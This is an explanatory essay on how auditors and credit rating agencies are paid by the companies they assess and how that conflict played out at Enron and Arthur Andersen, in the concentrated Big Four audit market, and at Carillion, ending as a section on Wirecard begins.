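# Auditors and credit rating agencies: when competing experts serve whoever pays them

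## How auditors and credit rating agencies are hired, paid and relied on

An auditor is an outside accounting firm that gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts present its financial position fairly. A credit rating agency grades debt by how likely the borrower is to repay, on a letter scale that starts at AAA and goes down. Shareholders, lenders, pension funds and regulators rely on both because few of them could inspect a company's books or work through the finances of several thousand borrowers. But the company that wants a good opinion usually chooses and pays the expert who gives it.

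That arrangement is old and legal, and in most years it causes no trouble. But it makes competition an awkward remedy when something goes wrong, because competition usually gets a better deal for the customer, and here the customer wants something different from the people who depend on the work.

### What the experts produce, and who pays

A company's managers draw up its accounts and the auditor tests them. The auditor's staff trace samples of transactions back to invoices and contracts, write to banks to confirm balances, watch stock counts, and question the managers' estimates, such as how much of the money customers owe will be paid. They do not check everything, and a "clean" opinion means the auditor has reasonable, but not absolute, assurance that the accounts contain no misstatement large enough to mislead a reader. An auditor who disagrees with the accounts can qualify the opinion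 or, in a bad case, call the accounts misleading as a whole. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does not normally accept a listed company's accounts with either opinion, so most disagreements end in private, with one side giving way.

Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a committee of a US company's outside directors has hired the auditor, set its fee and overseen its work, and shareholders usually vote on the choice afterwards. The company still pays the fee, and the auditor works daily with the managers whose figures it is testing.

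*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) describes a credit rating as a prediction of how likely a default is and how much lenders would recover. The usual scale runs AAA, AA, A, BBB, BB, B, CCC and on down to D, for default. Plus and minus signs divide most of the letters, and one step, such as from A to A-minus, is a notch. Everything from BBB-minus up is investment grade, and rules or contracts bar many investors from holding anything lower. Being rated one notch lower, at BB-plus instead of BBB-minus, can therefore deprive a borrower of a large share of its possible lenders.

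Most ratings today are issuer-pays, meaning that the borrower chooses and pays the agency, and anyone can read the rating for free. Agencies used to sell their ratings to investors, but switched in the early 1970s, around the time cheap photocopying spread. Standard & Poor's (S&P), the largest agency, said in 2008 that it charged corporate borrowers up to 0.0425% of most debt issues, with a minimum of $67,500. The fee on a $500 million bond could therefore reach $212,500. A better rating lowers the interest the borrower pays on the whole sum for years, so the borrower has much more reason to want a high rating than an accurate one.

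Economists call a service like this a credence good, meaning that the buyer cannot judge its quality even after receiving it, or only much later. An investor who reads a clean opinion on a company that never gets into trouble never learns how carefully the auditor checked. Ratings are harder still to judge because they are statements about likelihood. One default among BBB bonds does not prove the rating wrong, and only a long record across many bonds can show that an agency has become too lenient. Even that record can mislead, because an agency can rank borrowers correctly while rating them too high. *The credit rating industry* (1994), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that ratings ranked borrowers accurately by risk, but that the meaning of a given letter shifted over time and differed between agencies.

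### Demand that comes from the law

People wanted ratings before any rule required them. In 1909 John Moody published a book that sorted most listed US railroad bonds into letter grades, the first such grades for corporate securities. No regulator used them, and public information explained most of them. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2026) found that they still affected the market. Where Moody graded a bond lower than its price implied, its yield (the return buyers demand) rose. The gap between buying and selling prices also narrowed for the bonds he rated, which suggests that traders worried less about trading with someone better informed. By 1928, according to Bernstein and colleagues, 98% of US corporate debt carried a rating.

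Many large American companies likewise bought audits voluntarily before the 1930s. After the crash of 1929, Congress made them compulsory. The Securities Act of 1933 required companies selling securities to the public to supply accounts certified by an independent accountant, and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 led to yearly audits for listed companies. Congress considered using government auditors but left the work to private firms, which the companies would hire.

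In 1936 US bank regulators barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative, and other regulators later wrote similar rules for insurers and pension funds. In testimony to the US Senate, the economist Lawrence White (2009) objected that such rules gave the agencies' judgments "the force of law". In 1975 the SEC wanted to use ratings to set how much capital brokers must hold, so it created a category for agencies whose ratings would count, the nationally recognized statistical rating organization (NRSRO). It immediately gave Moody's, S&P and Fitch this status. According to the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, the SEC admitted only four more agencies over the next 25 years, published no criteria and gave no reasons for its refusals. Mergers brought the number back to three by the end of 2000.

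Congress replaced that discretion with a registration procedure in 2006, and by the end of 2023 there were ten NRSROs. An agency must register separately for each class of debt, and the SEC can still refuse. In March 2026 the SEC questioned whether Egan-Jones, a small agency, had the resources to grade government debt and asset-backed securities reliably, as Bloomberg Law's *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt* (2026) reported. In August it rejected the agency's application, according to a statement from Egan-Jones (2026). By statute, the SEC may not regulate the substance of a rating. It can examine whether an agency followed its own method, but it must leave users to judge the quality of that method.

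Demand for ratings can therefore survive a fall in their quality. Suppose every investor came to believe that one agency's BBB-minus really meant BB. A fund restricted to investment grade could still buy the bond, and the borrower would still need the rating to reach that fund, even if the rating carried almost no information. Cantor and Packer's *Multiple ratings and credit standards* pointed out that regulators treated the same rating from different agencies as the same risk, although most agencies outside the leading two gave significantly higher ratings on average. Differences in which borrowers each agency rated could account for at most half of the gap. The compulsion is even plainer with audits, because a listed company can replace an auditor it despises but cannot go without one.

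Regulation is only one reason the largest rating agencies dominate the market. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal regulators to remove ratings from their rules, but the leading agencies lost little market share. The SEC (2025) put the three largest agencies' share of outstanding ratings at 94.15% at the end of 2023, against 98.8% in 2007. (Government debt inflates the 2023 figure; without it, the share is about 79% by the same counts.) Fund managers' contracts and investment guidelines often name the agencies whose ratings count, as do the rules of some bond indices, so a borrower who wants to sell to those investors needs ratings from those agencies. The British market looks similar; the Financial Conduct Authority's *Credit Rating Agency UK market share report for 2024* classed it as highly concentrated.

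### Would more rivals help?

Many people have thought that competition among rating agencies makes ratings better. The president of the Investment Company Institute, the trade body for US investment funds, told a Senate committee that robust competition was the best way to keep ratings reliable, and Congress named competition among the aims of its 2006 law on credit rating agencies.

The case for competition is good but limited. A rival can expose an error. If one agency grades a bond three notches below the others, investors ask why, and an auditor who takes over a client may find what the last one missed. A rival can also take business from an expert who has grown careless. The economist Johannes Hörner has argued that a bad reputation is a real threat only when customers can go elsewhere, which a monopolist's customers cannot. And when two experts make mistakes independently, the second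 catches some of the errors the first missed. Becker and Milbourn cite evidence from a related trade, work by Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk that found benefits from competition among equity analysts, who forecast company profits. But institutional investors pay indirectly for those forecasts, which can be checked against actual profits within months.

But the argument works only if the person who notices the error also does the hiring. Under issuer-pays, an investor who thinks an agency is too generous cannot dismiss it. The borrower can, but won't do so for being too generous. Rivals may therefore take business from strict experts, rather than from lax ones as they would in an ordinary market.

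This can happen even when all the experts are honest. In ratings shopping, a client asks several agencies for a rating and uses only the most favourable. For example, a borrower that hears BB-plus from two agencies and BBB-minus from a third publishes only the third, so investors don't see the lower ratings. Companies can do something similar with audits by asking other firms how they would treat a disputed item. Shopping works only if the client can keep the unwanted opinions hidden. Becker and Milbourn doubt that it matters much for ordinary US corporate bonds, since Moody's and S&P rate essentially all of them whether or not the borrower pays.

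Catering is worse, because the expert lowers its own standard. For example, an agency whose method gives BB-plus relaxes an assumption until the method gives BBB-minus, because a rival has already offered that rating. Outsiders rarely see this happen, but SEC examiners reported one suggestive episode at a small agency they did not name. A senior employee who sold ratings spoke to an analyst about the need to act on numerous ratings, and the agency then hurriedly convened an unscheduled committee. The agency denied that the employee had tried to influence the ratings, and the examiners did not publish which way the ratings moved. SEC rules forbid anyone who takes part in sales from taking part in a rating. They also forbid an agency from rating for a client that supplied 10% or more of its revenue in the previous year. The second rule is hard for a new agency with few clients to meet, and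 the SEC temporarily exempted one entrant, Kroll Bond Rating Agency.

### When honesty pays

Experts have a reason to resist their clients because losing their reputation could put them out of business. Thomas McGuire, a former executive vice president of Moody's, said in 1995 that the agency's track record was its "bread and butter". Economists use the term "reputation rent" for the future profit an expert earns by being trusted and loses if exposed as unreliable. For example, an auditor whose name reassures lenders can charge more than an unknown firm for the same hours, and the extra profit is its reputation rent. The idea goes back to Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler's 1981 work on how firms keep promises that no court enforces.

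The argument fits in one line of algebra. Suppose an expert gains b once by giving a false favourable opinion. Outsiders discover the falsehood with probability p, and the expert then loses a rent R in every later period. A loss next period weighs less than a loss now, by a factor d between 0 and 1, and a loss two periods away weighs less by d². The losses add up to dR + d²R + d³R and so on, which comes to dR/(1−d). Honesty pays if

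b ≤ p × dR/(1−d).

The table takes b = 5 and d = 0.9 throughout.

| Situation | p | R | Expected loss from lying | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few rivals | 0.1 | 10 | 9 | Honesty |
| New rivals cut the rent | 0.1 | 4 | 3.6 | Lying |
| New rivals cut the rent and catch more errors | 0.15 | 4 | 5.4 | Honesty |
| Few rivals, but exposure comes ten periods later | 0.1 | 10 | 3.1 | Lying |

New rivals push down prices and take clients, so R falls and experts have less to lose by being careless. But rivals may also raise p, and the third row shows that a fairly small rise can offset the fall in R. Whether competition helps depends on which effect is larger, which differs from market to market, so it can't be settled by theory alone.

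The last row is perhaps the most worrying for ratings. Becker and Milbourn note that agencies first rate many corporate bonds ten or even 20 years before they mature. With a delay that long, even a large rent may not keep an expert honest. They add that a temporary boom in business makes cheating more tempting because current profits are large relative to future ones, which means that b rises in the inequality while R does not. Some evidence from calmer times points the other way. Daniel Covitz and Paul Harrison studied Moody's and S&P between 1997 and 2002 and found that concern for reputation outweighed the conflict of interest.

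The model leaves out a good deal, including courts and regulators, though investors do sue auditors over bad accounts. In the second row, a penalty of 14 for being exposed would make honesty as profitable as dishonesty. US rating agencies long had less to fear from lawsuits, because they could often defend a rating in court as an opinion protected by the constitutional right to free speech.

The model also leaves out errors made in good faith. Careful auditors miss clever frauds, and borrowers can go bankrupt even when their ratings were sound. If outsiders cannot tell these errors from dishonesty, honest experts sometimes lose their rent too, which makes honesty less valuable. Suppose that, in the first row, an honest expert has a 5% chance of disgrace and a liar has a 10% chance. Lying then adds only 5 percentage points to the risk, so the expected loss from lying falls from 9 to 4.5 and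 lying becomes profitable.

The model gives no weight to conscience. Many accountants and analysts would refuse to sign something false whatever it earned them, and their professions train them to refuse. But the model also treats a firm as one person who weighs gain against loss, when in practice the gain and the loss can fall on different people. SEC examiners criticized one small agency for evaluating its analysts in a way that rewarded them for producing ratings as fast as possible, regardless of quality. An analyst there could collect the reward that year, while any loss of reputation would come later and fall on the owners and on colleagues who had no part in the rating.

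## Arthur Andersen and Enron

Enron, an energy-trading company in Houston, filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001, the largest American company to have done so until then. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five firms that then audited most large listed companies. Andersen had approved Enron's accounts every year while Enron's managers used them to hide debt and inflate profit. The fraud had begun by 1997, about four years before the public learned of it. Andersen stopped auditing listed companies nine months after the bankruptcy.

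The common account, in which Andersen sold its opinion, is probably incomplete. Enron's fees do seem to have mattered, but they made up less than 1% of Andersen's income, and the rating agencies did no better even though they had little reason to fear losing Enron's business.

### How a partnership hid debt and produced profit

Enron's trading business depended on its investment-grade rating, and reporting all its debt would have put that rating at risk. Its managers therefore moved debt into special purpose entities, which are companies or partnerships set up for one narrow job, such as holding a power plant. A company could leave such an entity out of its accounts if an independent outsider controlled the entity and put up at least 3% of its capital, according to *Financial Oversight of Enron* (2002), a report by the staff of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs.

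Suppose Enron owns a stake in a power plant that its books value at $80 million. It sets up a partnership, to which an outsider contributes $3 million and a bank lends $97 million. The bank makes the loan because Enron has promised to repay it if the partnership can't. The partnership then buys the stake from Enron for $100 million. Enron reports a $20 million profit, and the loan does not appear among its debts because the partnership is the borrower.

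Now suppose the stake turns out to be worth only $60 million. The partnership sells it and gives the bank the money, and Enron has to pay the bank the other $37 million. The outsider loses only the $3 million it put in. Enron has kept $63 million for something it valued at $80 million, so it has lost $17 million on a sale that it reported as a $20 million profit.

If the partnership counts as part of Enron, Enron has sold the plant to itself, so the $20 million profit disappears and $97 million is added to Enron's debts. The auditor therefore has to judge who controls the partnership, whether the outsider's $3 million is really the outsider's own money and at risk, and whether Enron still bears the risk of owning the plant. In this example it does, because of the promise to the bank.

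It was hard to tell whether some of Enron's deals were sales or loans. Enron sold several assets to partnerships called LJM, which its own chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, ran. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*, Enron later bought back the asset in five of seven such sales, sometimes within months. The partnerships claimed a profit each time, even when the asset seemed to have lost value, which made them look much more like lenders than buyers.

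Another partnership, Chewco, failed the 3% test. In 1997 CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, wanted to leave an investment partnership it shared with Enron. Enron created Chewco to buy the fund's share and put Michael Kopper, an employee who reported to Fastow, in charge. The Los Angeles Times (2002) reported that Kopper and his domestic partner invested $125,000 and received $10.5 million in fees and returns. Most of the supposedly outside money came from the bank Barclays, which held $6.6 million in cash as security, which meant that much of the money was never at risk. In November 2001 Enron admitted that it should have included Chewco and related entities in its accounts, and cut its reported profits since 1997 by about $500 million.

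Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, told Congress in December 2001 that Enron had withheld crucial facts about Chewco from its auditors. He conceded that Andersen had misjudged a smaller entity, which accounted for about a fifth of the correction. If he was right about Chewco, even a conscientious auditor might have missed the problem. But Andersen knew a lot about the LJM deals, so that defence does not cover them.

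### What Andersen knew

In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $52 million, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Some of the other work involved transactions that Andersen later had to audit. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs found that Andersen had helped to design many deals that improved Enron's accounts but had no economic purpose. These included deals with four entities called the Raptors, which were supposed to protect Enron against falls in the value of its investments. The Raptors provided little real protection because they relied largely on Enron's own shares to pay any claim. When Enron closed them in 2001, it took a pre-tax loss of $710 million.

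Andersen's own papers show that its partners were uneasy. In their yearly assessment of Enron as a client, they mentioned "form over substance transactions", and Andersen warned Enron's board that some of the accounting was high-risk. The directors did little in response. They met about five times a year and spent less than an hour on even the most complicated deals.

In February 2001 Andersen's partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. An Andersen accountant, Michael Jones, wrote afterwards that they had discussed Fastow's conflicts of interest and how much he earned from the partnerships, according to Fox News (2015). They estimated that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year, judged that they could manage the risks, and kept the client. Andersen later called the meeting a standard annual review, according to The Independent's *Andersen considered dumping Enron a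 year ago*. That is probably true, but it doesn't help Andersen much, because it means the firm used its procedure for dropping dangerous clients to review Enron and kept it despite knowing the main facts about Fastow.

Andersen's treatment of Carl Bass is more damaging. Bass was a partner in the Professional Standards Group, which advised Andersen's auditors on difficult accounting and did not depend on any one client. From 1999 he objected to several of Enron's arrangements, including the Raptors. In 2000 he questioned a $50 million gain that Enron wanted to report on a deal with Blockbuster, the video rental chain. An Andersen executive wrote "Client sees need to replace Carl" in a handwritten note quoted in Fox News' *Andersen Whistleblower Was Removed*. Andersen reassigned Bass in 2001 after Enron executives complained, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Auditor Complained About Enron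 in 1999*.

Andersen had therefore found at least part of the problem. An expert inside the firm had given the right answer, and the client had him removed without having to change auditors.

Enron's board commissioned an inquiry, by Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002), which concluded that Andersen had failed in its professional duties and had not told the board of its concerns about controls over the partnerships. C.E. Andrews, a senior Andersen partner, replied that the inquiry was an attempt to protect Enron's leaders by blaming others (CNN Money, *Enron scathed in report*, 2002). He had reason to question its independence, because Herbert Winokur had been an Enron director throughout the fraud, but the e-mails came from Andersen's own files.

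### The other experts

Wall Street banks employ analysts who tell investors which shares to buy, and fifteen of them at large firms covered Enron. All fifteen were recommending the shares on 17 October 2001, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported on Fastow's partnerships. Ten still recommended them on 8 November, when Enron admitted that its accounts had been wrong for more than four years.

Enron sold shares and bonds about 30 times in 2000 and 2001, and the banks that employed the analysts competed hard for the fees. In 1998 bankers at Merrill Lynch told the firm's president that Enron was threatening to take its business elsewhere because of an analyst's unfavourable recommendation. The analyst soon left, and the replacement immediately changed the recommendation to "buy". The threat worked because Enron could hire one of Merrill's competitors instead.

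People who did not need Enron's business often judged the company more accurately. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs cited a count in which six of eight independent investment newsletters had told readers to sell before November 2001. In May 2001 a small research firm, Off Wall Street, valued the shares at $30 when they were trading at nearly $60, partly because Enron relied heavily on deals with Fastow's partnerships. James Chanos, an investor who had begun betting against Enron in November 2000, took his doubts to two of the Wall Street analysts, who dismissed them. All these critics worked from public documents.

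The comparison is suggestive but not quite fair. Chanos stood to make money if the shares fell, and sceptics who turned out to be right are easier to remember than those who were wrong. A fairer comparison would also include the healthy companies that the same critics told people to sell.

The rating agencies' conduct is harder to explain by who paid them. In March 2000 Moody's, S&P and Fitch all rated Enron at BBB-plus or its equivalent, and none lowered the rating until late October 2001. They kept it at investment grade until 28 November, four days before the bankruptcy. Enron paid for its ratings, but the Senate staff doubted that this explained the agencies' conduct, since a borrower had only three approved agencies to choose from and could hardly threaten to leave. The agencies had also refused Enron's repeated requests for a higher rating, which would be unexpected if they were catering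 to it.

Carelessness explains more of the rating agencies' failure over Enron. Companies could tell the agencies things that they kept from investors, so the agencies had better access to information than any stock analyst. But S&P's analysts had not read Enron's proxy statement, a yearly document for shareholders, which named Fastow as the head of a partnership trading with Enron. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Rating the Raters* (2002) records a hearing at which Senator Jim Bunning read out what two agency analysts had told *Fortune* magazine in March 2001. Asked how Enron made its money, the S&P analyst had answered "If you figure it out, let me know", and the Fitch analyst had answered "Do you have a year?"

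The agencies said they had relied on Andersen's audits. A Wall Street analyst had told the committee that the agencies' confidence supported his own recommendation. Many of these opinions rested on the same audit, so their mistakes were not independent. An investor who saw a clean audit, three good ratings and fifteen recommendations therefore had fewer than nineteen separate opinions to rely on.

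By November the agencies also had to consider the effects of a downgrade. Enron was trying to merge with a rival, Dynegy, and a junk rating could have ended both the merger and the company. When Moody's considered a junk rating, senior executives of Citigroup and J.P. Morgan Chase, the banks financing the merger, contacted its management. The banks agreed to change the deal's terms to address its concerns, and Moody's kept Enron one notch above junk. S&P cut Enron to the same level that day, which allowed one group of creditors to demand $690 million under an agreement the agencies had not known about. Egan-Jones, a rating agency paid by investors, had been an early critic of Enron.

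The SEC also failed, even though taxpayers fund it and it has no clients. It did not review any of Enron's annual reports after the one for 1997. It had few staff for the work and assumed that private auditors would catch fraud.

### Was Andersen a rogue firm?

If the problem was just that Andersen was a bad firm, clients could easily solve it by moving to a better one. Andersen had been in trouble before Enron. It had audited Waste Management, which overstated its profits by more than $1 billion in the 1990s, and Sunbeam, a maker of household appliances that also published false accounts.

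But the other four had failures of their own. PricewaterhouseCoopers (now PwC) audited MicroStrategy, Ernst & Young (now EY) audited Cendant, KPMG audited Xerox and Rite Aid, and Deloitte audited Adelphia. All five companies had serious accounting scandals. These examples show only that no firm was immune, since they leave out the thousands of audits in which nothing went wrong.

In *Was Arthur Andersen Different?* (2004), Theodore Eisenberg and Jonathan Macey compared how often each large accounting firm's clients had to restate their accounts, meaning correct figures they had already published. They followed about 1,000 large listed companies from 1997 to 2001 and allowed for differences in size, industry, region and year. Andersen's clients did not restate significantly more often than its rivals' clients.

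That is fairly good evidence against Andersen having been unusually bad in general. But a restatement counts once whether it corrects a small error or half a billion dollars of false profit, and undiscovered errors don't count at all. Restatements were also rare enough that a modest difference between firms could go undetected.

Andersen's Houston office may have been worse than the firm as a whole. Gopal Krishnan (2005) found that its clients were slower to reflect bad news in their reported profits than Houston companies audited by other large firms. This fits with the Houston team overriding objections from Bass, who worked outside it. A firm can have respectable standards on average and still let a local partner give way to an important client.

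Andersen's rivals had chances to notice problems at Enron and Andersen. In 1999 PricewaterhouseCoopers gave Enron an opinion that the terms of one deal with a Fastow partnership were fair. The large firms also inspected one another's work under a system that their trade body ran. Deloitte, the latest firm to inspect Andersen, reported in January 2002, a month after Enron's bankruptcy, that Andersen's quality controls gave reasonable assurance of sound work. Each inspecting firm knew that another large firm would soon inspect it, and that a harsh report might invite one back.

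### Did the fees buy the opinion?

In a television interview quoted by CFO, Berardino mocked the idea that Andersen had gone easy on Enron for money, saying that even $100 million a year would be a small sum for a firm with $10 billion in revenue. Enron's actual fees in 2000 were about half of 1% of Andersen's revenue. But that share doesn't measure the pressure on David Duncan, the partner in charge of the audit. Enron was his one main client, and losing it could have ended his career at the firm.

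Two large studies tried to measure the effect of fees. In *Does size matter?*, Kenneth Reynolds and Jere Francis (2000) compared each client of the five big firms with the other clients of the same local office. If dependence on a client makes auditors lenient, an office should be most lenient with its biggest clients. They looked at how often auditors warned that a struggling company might not survive, and at accruals, the part of reported profit not yet received as cash, which managers can inflate with optimistic estimates. On both measures, auditors were stricter with their larger clients. Reynolds and Francis concluded that auditors were protecting their reputations, since the failure of a big client brings more lawsuits and worse publicity.

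David Larcker and Scott Richardson (2004) reached a similar conclusion by studying fees. Companies that paid their auditors more, for audits or for other work, tended to have smaller accruals, which suggests closer control. But companies that spent a larger *share* of their fees on non-audit work had larger accruals, as earlier research had also found. Only about 8.5% of the companies in the sample accounted for this second result.

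These studies make it hard to believe that large fees usually corrupt auditors. They are weaker evidence about Enron, because a fraud on that scale is rare and can be missed in an average over thousands of companies. The danger might lie in the 8.5%. All the clients in both studies also chose and paid their auditors, so if being hired by the client makes every auditor somewhat lenient, comparing large clients with small ones won't reveal it.

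In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits*, Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2002) argue that the main problem is unconscious bias rather than corruption. People who want to reach a conclusion examine the evidence against it more critically than the evidence for it, without noticing. This bias easily affects accounting because so many figures are estimates. Auditors also review numbers that someone else has proposed, and people tend to accept proposals they would not have made themselves. The harm from refusing a client is immediate and personal, while the harm from agreeing falls later on investors the auditor has never met. An auditor who lets a small problem pass one year has a reason to let a larger one pass the next, since objecting would expose the earlier mistake.

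They tested part of this on 139 professional auditors, who read five ambiguous cases and judged whether the accounting complied with the rules. Half were asked to imagine that they had been hired by the company, and half that they had been hired by someone doing business with it. The first group was on average 30% more likely to approve the accounts. Imagining a different employer was enough to bias their judgment, but the experiment doesn't show how large the bias is in real audits, because no one in it could lose a client or be sued.

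The theory could explain how capable partners persuaded themselves in February 2001 that they could manage the risks, but it explains the removal of Bass less well. His objections were explicit, and the note about replacing him plainly records what the client wanted. The partners on the account may have sincerely believed that Bass was too rigid, and Enron may have made sure it was in their interest to believe it.

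The two explanations call for different remedies. If the problem is consulting fees, banning consulting for audit clients should help a great deal. The SEC proposed broad restrictions in June 2000, and the accounting profession fought them. Enron's chairman, Kenneth Lay, wrote to the SEC to oppose them, and it later emerged that Andersen had urged him to write and helped with the letter. The final rule mainly required companies to disclose what they paid their auditors.

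After Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which barred auditors from selling certain services to audit clients, including bookkeeping, the design of financial information systems, appraisals and investment banking. It also required audit firms to replace the lead partner on each audit after five years. But under the new law, Enron could still have paid Andersen $25 million a year for its audit, and could still have switched to another auditor. Bazerman and his colleagues argued that auditors also needed fixed-term contracts during which clients could not dismiss them.

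### The end of Andersen

Andersen's handling of the evidence destroyed it in the end. On 12 October 2001 Nancy Temple, an Andersen lawyer, e-mailed colleagues to remind them of the firm's document policy, which was to keep an audit's final papers and discard the rest. On 23 October, after Enron had announced an SEC inquiry, Duncan called an urgent meeting of his managers about following the policy. The staff shredded paper and deleted files until at least 9 November, by which time Andersen had received a subpoena. Dozens of people took part. Investigators had not found one who objected, according to the opening statement in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Destruction of Enron-Related Documents by Andersen Personnel* (2002). Andersen itself disclosed the destruction to Congress and the Justice Department.

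The Justice Department announced criminal charges against the whole firm in March 2002, and a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in June. The trial was about the destruction of documents, so the jury never decided whether Andersen's audits had been honest. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge had let the jury convict without finding that Andersen knew it was doing wrong. Prosecutors could have tried the firm again, since the Court had not declared it innocent, but they had little reason to because it had shrunk from about 85,000 employees to about 200.

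Andersen's collapse does not settle whether the fear of losing public trust keeps auditors honest. Paul Chaney and Kirk Philipich (2002) found that the shares of Andersen's other clients fell by about 2% when the firm admitted the shredding, perhaps because investors had begun to doubt those audits too. Karen Nelson, Richard Price and Brian Rountree (2008) disagreed, arguing that other news had affected many of the same companies at the same time. The clients' departures are also ambiguous evidence, because SEC rules do not let a convicted firm audit listed companies. Once Andersen was charged, a client had reason to leave even if it still trusted the firm completely.

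Reputation had already failed as a deterrent. Andersen risked about $10 billion a year in revenue to keep a client that might bring in $100 million a year. On one year's figures, a 1% chance of ruin would have been enough to justify dropping Enron. The partners who met in February 2001 may have thought the risk was smaller, and experience gave them some grounds. Andersen had survived Sunbeam with a $110 million settlement, and that June it settled the SEC's case over Waste Management with a $7 million fine, less than two months of Enron's fees.

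Duncan and his team had the most to gain from satisfying Enron, but the risk fell on the 85,000 people whose jobs depended on the firm's reputation, nearly all of whom had never worked on the account. Bass, whose job was to protect that reputation, did not have the power to stop Duncan's team.

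## The Big Four and concentrated audit markets

Andersen's collapse left the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) to audit most of the world's large listed companies. Each is a network of national partnerships that share a name and methods. With so few firms, clients and regulators may have no alternative when one of them does bad work. In auditing, this is a more serious problem than high prices, the usual concern in markets with few sellers. It is much less clear that having so few firms makes audits worse.

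### From eight firms to four

Until 1989 there were eight large firms. Two mergers that year created EY and Deloitte, and in 1998 Price Waterhouse and Coopers & Lybrand merged to form PwC. Congress later asked the GAO, its investigative agency, to study the effects. For *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), the GAO interviewed partners who had taken part in the mergers. The partners said their clients had been growing and expanding abroad, and that merging was the quickest way to gain foreign offices and industry specialists. It also spread the cost of computers and training over more work. Some firms merged mainly to avoid falling behind rivals that had already merged.

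By 2003 the Big Four audited 78% of US public companies by number and 99% by sales. At the end of 2025 they audited companies worth about 80% of the US stock market, according to figures from the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), reported in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026). The 2025 figure is based on market value, so it doesn't show that the firms' share has fallen since 2003. In Britain the Big Four carried out 87% of audits of the FTSE 350, the largest companies on the London Stock Exchange, in 2024 and earned 98% of the fees, according to *Audit market and competition developments* (2025) by the UK audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC).

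Four firms can still compete hard on price. GAO tested this with a model in which clients choose their auditor on price alone and larger firms can operate at lower cost. The model predicted market shares close to the real ones, so the concentration did not prove that competition had broken down. After inflation, audit fees had also stayed flat or fallen slightly between 1989 and the mid-1990s.

But a fifth large firm was unlikely to emerge. The Big Four had on average more than five times as many professional staff below partner level as the next three firms. When GAO's economists simulated mergers among smaller firms, the merged firms were still too small to compete seriously for the biggest clients. Smaller firms also told GAO that the risk of lawsuits and the cost of insurance put them off large audits. Accounting firms are partnerships, so they cannot easily raise outside money to expand.

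### How a company runs out of auditors

A large company often has fewer than four firms to choose from, because an auditor must be independent of its client. Suppose an international bank wants to replace Deloitte. EY is installing the bank's accounting software, so it could not independently check a system it had built. KPMG has too few banking specialists in the countries where the bank operates. That leaves PwC, which may guess that it is the only bidder.

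GAO found that conflicts of interest, independence rules and the need for industry expertise often cut the number of eligible audit firms to three or fewer. A company can widen its choice by ending an audit firm's consulting contract early enough, but the firm may prefer to keep the contract rather than bid for the audit.

The shortage of large audit firms also constrains regulators. PwC audited 28% of the FTSE 350 in 2024, so if it closed, nearly 100 large British companies would need a new auditor at once, and for some, none of the other three might be eligible. The US Justice Department faced this problem in 2005, when KPMG admitted to selling illegal tax shelters. Prosecutors had charged Andersen three years earlier, but they let KPMG pay $456 million and accept outside supervision instead of facing trial. Many observers concluded that the government could not risk losing another large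 firm.

If that is right, it weakens the main incentive for honesty. After a scandal, a firm whose clients have no alternative can keep much of the extra profit it earns from its reputation, and a fine may be its main punishment.

### Carillion

Carillion, a British company that built hospitals and roads and ran services for schools, prisons and the army, collapsed in January 2018. It had liabilities of nearly £7 billion and only £29 million in cash. All of the Big Four had worked for it. KPMG had audited its accounts throughout its 19-year existence, for £29 million in total. Deloitte had received more than £10 million as its internal auditor, testing its controls and advising on risk. In the company's last six months, EY had charged £10.8 million for advice on rescuing it. PwC had at different times advised the company, its pension schemes and the government on Carillion's contracts.

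Profits in construction depend heavily on estimates. Suppose a builder agrees to put up a hospital for £100 million and expects it to cost £95 million. Halfway through, the builder can report £2.5 million, half of the expected profit. But if by then it expects the hospital to cost £110 million, it must report the whole £10 million loss at once.

Carillion's managers faced a choice like this over a real hospital contract in Liverpool. In November 2016 an internal review concluded that the contract was losing 12.7%. The managers instead recorded a profit margin of 4.9% in the accounts, which improved that year's results by about £53 million.

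On 1 March 2017 KPMG gave Carillion's 2016 accounts a clean opinion. In July Carillion announced that its contracts were worth £845 million less than it had thought. It soon raised the figure to £1.045 billion, about as much as its profits from the previous seven years combined.

Two House of Commons committees concluded in a joint report in May 2018 that KPMG had been complicit in Carillion's aggressive accounting by not challenging it, and that Deloitte had either missed the risks or failed to press the board about them. They also criticized the FRC as too passive. In 2023 the FRC fined KPMG £21 million for its audits of Carillion. It found that the auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinions and had failed to respond to many signs that the company's core business was losing money. KPMG's UK chief executive, Jon Holt, accepted the findings and said the work had been very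 bad.

In a separate case, when FRC inspectors checked the 2016 audit, KPMG staff gave them meeting minutes and other papers that the staff had created after the audit and passed off as original. The FRC fined the firm £14.4 million in 2022 for misleading inspectors about this audit and another client's. The two fines together were more than KPMG had earned from 19 years of auditing Carillion, but only a little over 1% of its UK revenue for one year.

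The shortage of auditors is hard to blame for any of this. Carillion could have replaced KPMG at any time in those 19 years, but its managers had little reason to want a stricter auditor. The shortage mattered more after the collapse. The official in charge of the liquidation needed a large accounting firm to run it and chose PwC without a competition, because the other three Big Four firms had conflicts of interest. PwC charged £20.4 million for the first eight weeks.

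### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German company that processed card payments, failed in June 2020. EY had audited it for about a decade and approved its accounts every year up to 2018. This time KPMG raised the alarm.

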